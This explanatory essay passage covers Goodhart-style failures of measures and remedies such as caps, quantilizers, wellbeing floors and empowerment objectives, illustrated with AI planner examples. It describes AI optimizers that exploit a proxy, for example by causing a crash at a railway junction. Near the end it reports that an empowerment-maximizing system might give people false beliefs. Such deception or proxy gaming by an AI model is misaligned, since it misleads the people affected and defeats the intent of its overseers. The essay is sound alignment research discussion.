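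Using several indicators also reduces noise. If four indicators each have a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors of the same size, their average has a reliability of 0.8. Manheim recommends additional indicators for another reason, which is to cover outcomes that the score would otherwise omit. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education don't affect it. Adding even a crude measure of time spent on art would make the school less likely to drop art. This can limit the extremal failures in which an optimizer reduces everything the indicator omits as far as possible.

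Using several indicators does less to limit causal failure, because people can sometimes raise several of them by the same route. Manheim notes that testing more subjects doesn't protect against pupils cheating, and the extra tests take time from lessons. Similarly, employment, hours worked and total earnings could all rise if a government made it impossible to refuse a job.

### Secret, changing and capped measures

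Manheim also considers keeping a measure secret, choosing part of it after people have acted, and setting its weights at random. All of these make it harder to exploit a formula's quirks. But people can gradually work out a secret formula by seeing who gets rewarded, and the officials who know it may have reasons to leak it. Choosing the weights afterwards delays feedback and can seem unfair. None of these remedies reduces luck, and they only work when one party sets the measure and another responds to it. A ministry that searches for the policy with the highest U has to know U, and an AI planner needs some objective to plan with. But the ministry could keep a second measure from the planner and use it as an audit.

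A cap rewards people for reaching a level of the indicator but not for exceeding it. This weakens the incentive to go to extremes, so a cap mainly addresses extremal failure. In the railway junction example, an AI system scores a crash at 1.0 and the best safe state at 0.9. With a cap of 0.85, both states count as good enough. If the system picks between them according to their initial probabilities, it causes a crash about 3% of the time, whereas a maximizer always causes one. But the cap gives the system no reason to prefer the safe state, so if a crash took slightly less effort, it might choose the crash every time.

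Caps do little about causal failure. The New Jersey transplant team was only trying to keep its survival rate from falling too low, and it kept an unresponsive man alive to do so. A cap can also become a target. Manheim cites the observation that airlines schedule crews close to the legal limit on working hours, which may leave the crews more overworked than before the limit existed. He adds that people may stop improving once they reach the required level, even where more improvement would be better.

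### Picking at random from the top

A quantilizer is an optimizer that deliberately does not take the best-scoring option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. One of her worries was that an agent told to win money on the stock market might accidentally crash the market if its objective left that out. A quantilizer works in four steps:

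1. Start with a range of actions that are acceptable on the whole, and a probability for each. For a planner, these could be employment policies that governments have ordinarily adopted.
2. Rank the actions by U.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, such as 10%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

This procedure can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was at the start, or ten times if q is 10%. Rare disasters therefore stay fairly rare, even if they have the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the chance of taking the rotten one is small even if the quantilizer can't identify it.

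Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies. One would be a disaster and has the highest score. Another 60 force people to work and have the next highest scores. The other 939 raise employment less but leave people free to refuse work.

| How the planner chooses | Disaster | Compulsion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 93.9% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 60% | 39% |
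| At random from the top 5% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer nearly always avoids the disaster, which is an extremal failure. But it can still select compulsion, a causal failure that is common among ordinary policies, and a stricter quantilizer does so more often. The protection comes entirely from the starting range of policies. *Embedded Agency* questions where a trustworthy range would come from, and one drawn from past government policies would include benefit sanctions and forced labour.

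Quantilizers also lose some of the benefits of optimization. When the only problem is normal noise with a reliability of 0.5, a random pick from the top 10% has an expected V of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for the best of a thousand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how strongly a system optimizes would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. According to the paper, the intuition behind such limits is that cheating takes more optimization to discover than the desired behaviour does, but the Kenyan exam prizes are a counterexample.

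The protection also weakens with repeated use. If each decision carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions is 63%. Cross and colleagues still recommend designs such as quantilizers, because they doubt that training alone can remove every dangerous error from an AI system's objective. How to train a quantilizer remains an open problem, according to a comment posted on the newsletter of the research group Forethought.

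### Floors under wellbeing

Two papers from August 2026 propose giving AI systems better objectives. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would measure how an AI system affects six kinds of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine surveys with administrative data such as sickness absence, and propose an objective of the form

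U = α × commercial results + β × measured flourishing,

where α and β are weights. They want β to grow as AI makes goods more abundant.

In a weighted sum, a large gain in profit can offset a loss of health. Ruan and colleagues therefore add floors to the rules for approving a system. No dimension may fall below an agreed level, no substantially affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and gains elsewhere cannot offset a breach. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months and uses the later units as a comparison group. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. Under these rules, the company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

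The comparison group makes causal failure easier to detect, particularly if the company chooses the order of the units at random. The floors limit extremal failure by preventing anything the company measures from collapsing. But the freedom to refuse a job has no dimension of its own and is measured only indirectly, through questions about topics such as autonomy and economic choice, so Programme B could pass if people had grown used to having no alternative. The floors are also separate from the formula, so a system trained on the formula alone would learn to trade one kind of wellbeing for another.

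Regressional failure remains, and the proposal may make it worse. Ruan and colleagues would compare projects by their "return on flourishing", the gain in flourishing divided by the cost. An error of one point in the measured gain changes this ratio by 0.01 for a project that costs 100 units and by 1 for a project that costs one unit. Ranking many projects by this ratio would therefore favour cheap ones whose gains were overestimated by chance. Noise also affects the floors. Six dimensions and four groups of workers make 24 checks, and if each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless project has a 71% chance of failing at least one.

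Ruan and colleagues say their measure is not ready for use as an AI system's reward function. They have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they call for pilots first.

### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from Sen's idea and try to measure people's options directly. Their AI system does not try to learn what anyone actually wants. For each person and each goal she might have, it estimates c, the chance that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. With the settings they favour, her score is

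log₂ (sum of c² over all possible goals).

Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty and without delay scores log₂ k bits. If each way of dividing the week counts as a goal, the three employed parents Ana, Bea and Cora score 2, 1 and 0 bits. Programme B would deprive 97 people of the choice between working and not working, which counts for 1 bit.

To combine the scores, Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with few options. A parameter determines how much more. If it is 3, no gain for seven other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person losing her only bit.

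A score that counts the option to refuse would reduce the causal failure in which a government raises attainment by removing that option. It would also remove one reason to reshape what people want, because it covers goals they might have as well as those they do. An optimizer could still game the score. For instance, replacing the choice between one job and none with a choice among four nearly identical jobs would raise the score from 1 bit to 2 if each job counted as a separate goal.

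Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so their system would maximize it only softly. It would choose actions at random, with a probability proportional to

2^(β × U),

where U is now the expected long-term score and a larger β means stronger optimization. This limits extremal failure less reliably than a quantilizer does, because it starts from equal probabilities for all available actions, however unusual they are. At the railway junction, an optimizer of power 10 caused a crash 7% of the time when crashes began with a probability of 1%. If the four states begin with equal probabilities, the same power produces a crash 70% of the time.

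Another causal failure remains possible. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would make it harder for those people to reach their goals. It might do this where everyone would be better off cooperating but nobody expects the others to. They propose a penalty for such deception but doubt whether it counts as a fault, since the system would deceive people only when doing so increased people's power as Heitzig and Potham measure it.

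Regressional failure arises from errors in the system's model of the world. The system uses this model to compute people's options, so the action with the highest score will often be one whose benefits the model overestimates. Soft maximization makes the system less likely to pick that action, but does not correct the estimate. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, particularly about how people behave. Their results come from proofs and simple hypothetical situations. They plan a second paper on estimating the score in larger settings, and they want independent researchers to try to break the approach.
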